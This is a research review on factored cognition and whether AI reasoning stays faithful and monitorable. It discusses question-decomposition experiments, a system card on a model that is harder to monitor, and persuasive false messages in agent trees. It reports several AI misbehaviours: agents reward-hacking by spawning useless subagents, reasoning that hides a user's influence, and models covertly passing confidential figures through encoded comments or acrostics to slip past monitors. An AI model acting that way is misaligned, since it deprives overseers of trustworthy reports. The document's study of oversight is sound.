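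Christiano answered that models had learned to reason in writing almost entirely by copying people. He expected models trained end to end to keep using reasoning and subtasks that at least looked sensible to a person, and thought that such training would add little to their performance. But he agreed that as models improved, their written reasoning on questions of any given difficulty would become less faithful, because a better model can answer the same questions without it.

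Christiano and the reader were both partly right. As the reader predicted, developers now train models to reason, and in some cases to delegate, by rewarding success on whole tasks. The models still write reasoning that people can mostly follow, and the recursive agents of Gandhi and colleagues still divide their work into recognisable parts, such as items to make or sections of a transcript. Christiano's expectation about reward hacking looks too optimistic. Agents have learned to start useless subagents to collect a bonus, and reward hacking is now common enough that OpenAI tests whether a monitor can detect it.

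### Subquestions in separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether dividing a question makes a model's reasoning easier to trust. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. The experiment is now dated because its model, a relative of Claude 1.3, lacked the training in long written reasoning that newer models get.

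Suppose the question is whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model first writes two subquestions, one asking when each band formed. It answers each in a fresh context that contains only that subquestion, which gives 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore. The model can then write more subquestions that use these answers. When it has enough information, it receives the original question again with all the subquestions and their answers, and chooses a final answer.

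The researchers compared this with chain of thought, where a model reasons step by step in one text, and with a version where the model wrote and answered its subquestions in a single context. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
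| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every example had the answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

The second row is roughly the share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short, averaged over all the possible cutoff points. A model that gives the same answer with half its reasoning missing probably did not need that half. The third row covers errors that the researchers put into the reasoning. With chain of thought, the model still kept its answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

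The fourth row matters most for oversight. The researchers added a sentence in which the user said they thought a particular wrong answer was correct. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, yet the reasoning never mentioned the user's suggestion as a cause. A reviewer reading only that reasoning could not have found out what had gone wrong.

Separate contexts reduced the loss by more than half, because a worker that gets only a question about The Shins cannot see what the user suggested. Answering subquestions in a single context led to a larger loss than chain of thought did. So the question-and-answer format alone did not protect the model, and the benefit probably came from hiding the rest of the task, which is evidence for the idea behind self-contained subtasks.

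The protection reduced accuracy by 4.2 points. On elementary science questions, the divided method scored 85.7 per cent, compared with 88.0 per cent when the model saw worked examples and answered without written reasoning. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context, then repeated them instead of correcting them. When a mistake in one step changes a third of the answers, a reviewer can be more confident that the answers depend on the stated steps, but the user also gets more wrong answers when workers make mistakes.

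Radhakrishnan and colleagues had no independent record of how the model really reasoned, so they could measure faithfulness only indirectly. They also put some effort into preparing 14 example questions with good subquestions, which an ordinary user would not provide.

### The shortcut around the reports

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the problem in a way that helps to explain this result. Let P be the prompt, C the written reasoning and A the answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning:

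P → C → A

Unfaithful reasoning also has a shortcut, P → A. The reasoning may look plausible and even agree with the answer, but the model would have given the same answer without it.

Separate contexts stop the workers from taking the shortcut, because they never see P, but the node that combines their answers can still take it, because it has to know the question. That probably explains most of the remaining loss of 9.2 points. Similarly, an orchestrator in a research product reads the user's whole request and can favour the answer the user seems to want, whatever its subagents report. Tran and Kiela found a related failure in their sequential teams, which sometimes had the right answer in their reasoning but gave a different one at the end.

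Newer tests suggest that the problem persists in single models. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect, and when models trained by reinforcement learning use a hint, they acknowledge it less than 20 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that one favourable comparison covered only three reasoning models and one kind of hint. It also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing. A model that writes nothing false can still be hard to monitor if it omits the factor that decided its answer.

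Researchers could apply the same tests to messages between agents. They could change a subagent's cost estimate from $2 billion to $4 billion and see whether the orchestrator's recommendation changes. They could also put a hint in a brief and check whether the subagent's report mentions it. If the recommendation stayed the same after large changes to every report, the reports would be of little use for oversight, however clear they were.

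*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also links the role of written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. Factored cognition divides a task into easier pieces, so a node may answer without using its written reasoning, and the reviewer can then rely only on the answer. This is acceptable when the answer is easy to check, such as one move in the Towers of Hanoi, but less so when it is a judgment, such as whether a design serves elderly passengers well.

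### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the new model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main tests, a monitor model answers questions about what the tested model did. For example, researchers add a patient's opinion to a health question, and the monitor must say whether the opinion influenced the tested model's answer.

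The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. The monitor's input was sometimes only the model's reasoning, sometimes only its actions and final answers, and sometimes everything.

Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor saw only the reasoning, and at most lengths of output when the monitor saw everything. The main cause was that Astra's reasoning was shorter, more often empty, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, but two tests still showed a difference. On the health questions, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent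 justification.

Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and final answers. Of the three comparisons, this one most resembles a tree of delegated work, where nodes send one another their answers but not their private reasoning. In two of the tests, including the one with patients' opinions, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them.

In another test the higher score was less reassuring, because the two models used different methods to secretly pass on the same confidential figures. Astra hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. Across all the tests, monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, so a reviewer who reads only the messages in a tree misses useful evidence.

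OpenAI also measured how well the models could control what they wrote while reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions such as alternating capital and small letters in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for an earlier model. When asked to identify an official from a nickname while thinking about something else, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk in its reasoning and still gave the right answer.

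OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk may mostly concern tasks a model can do without written reasoning. Small subtasks often need no written reasoning. A developer who divides a job finely may therefore have more messages to inspect, with less written reasoning behind each one.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI adds that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them. That qualification is fair for those findings, but the shorter and less informative reasoning also appeared in tests without such instructions.

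The model's design may make this worse over time. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were alarmed by the reported use of looped transformers, which reuse the same layers to do more computation before writing anything. They worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. If that happens, the messages between nodes may be the only reasoning people can still read. Developers would then have a stronger reason to divide work, but each message would have more hidden computation behind it.

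### Persuasive messages in a large tree

Even perfectly readable messages can mislead whoever is at the top. Wentworth warned that in a very large HCH tree, the most persuasive messages reach the top even if they are false. As in natural selection, nobody has to intend this result. People also tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, and an answer without counter-evidence is more likely to move up the tree.

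Whether this selection helps or hurts depends on what the most convincing messages are like. Suppose a tree produces 500 true warnings and 500 false ones, each with a persuasiveness score, and the most persuasive of the thousand reaches the top. The true warnings' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the false warnings' scores average 0.

| Standard deviation of false warnings | Chance that a true warning beats a false one in a single comparison | Chance that the warning at the top is true |
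|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 97% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.3% |

In the first row, selection makes the tree much more reliable than any of its workers. In the second row, a worker who compares two warnings still picks the true one two times out of three, but the tree almost always delivers a false one. The only difference is that false warnings vary more. That could happen because a person who invents a claim, even by mistake, can make it more striking than the facts would allow. The numbers are made up, but they show that a tree can be unreliable even when its workers are sensible.

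Frequent experiments, which one participant in the debate proposed, could change this. In the example, five independent tests that each catch half of the false warnings would cut them from 500 to about 16. The warning at the top would then be true about 70 per cent of the time, even in the second row.

Wentworth welcomed experiments and also expected alert workers to watch for messages that spread because they are catchy. He was not confident this would be enough, and thought the same kind of selection does considerable damage to society today. Another participant agreed that such selection could become a major problem but saw no good real-world evidence that it alone would make teams useless.

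The available experiments test parts of this argument. Ought's judges tended to believe what they read, and debate made Fortuna and Bertalanič's models agree more with each other without making them more accurate. Both findings suggest that discussion alone does not reliably catch false claims. In the Bun port, by contrast, dozens of instances could all have claimed success, but a million automatic checks showed which claims were wrong.

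None of these experiments had many levels of agents choosing which free-text messages to pass up, which is the feature that matters most. Most products have one layer of subagents, and an orchestrator that reads all five of its reports hardly selects among them. MAKER had a million steps, but its workers could return only a move and a position. To test the argument, researchers could plant striking false warnings at the bottom of a deep tree of agents and count how many levels up the warnings are passed, with and without tools for checking them.

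### Cheap and honest nodes

Some supporters of factored cognition hope it can work without fully aligned nodes. A fully aligned node would understand what the user wants and act on it even in unfamiliar situations, which is very hard to verify. The weaker standard is that each node works only on its own question and reports openly and honestly what it found. Such a node need not share anyone's values, just as a surveyor can measure a site accurately without caring whether the city builds a tram line there.

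When a node uses little computation on each question, developers can run many copies and check their work, and there is less room for thinking that never reaches the answer. Ought made a similar point about limiting computation that nobody can interpret, and described a good component as one whose role makes sense without knowing the overall objective.

Honesty in this sense is much easier to test than alignment. Researchers can add a hint and see whether the node acknowledges it, or alter a stated reason and see whether the conclusion changes. They can also ask an outsider to explain a message between two nodes. Current reasoning models usually fail to acknowledge the hint in their private reasoning. Astra's more candid final answers suggest that developers may be able to make the messages honest even when the reasoning behind them is incomplete, but this evidence comes from only two tests.

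Some problems also remain when every node is honest. A worker given a self-contained subtask cannot judge the purpose of the whole task, so someone who sees the whole tree has to. Honest nodes also cannot recognise an obfuscated argument if none of them can find its flaw.

The standard also becomes harder to meet as nodes grow. A worker who looks up one bus fare can report everything relevant in a sentence. A subagent that has read two hundred documents has to leave nearly all of that material out of a one-page report, and it can mislead the orchestrator through what it chooses to include, even if every sentence is true.
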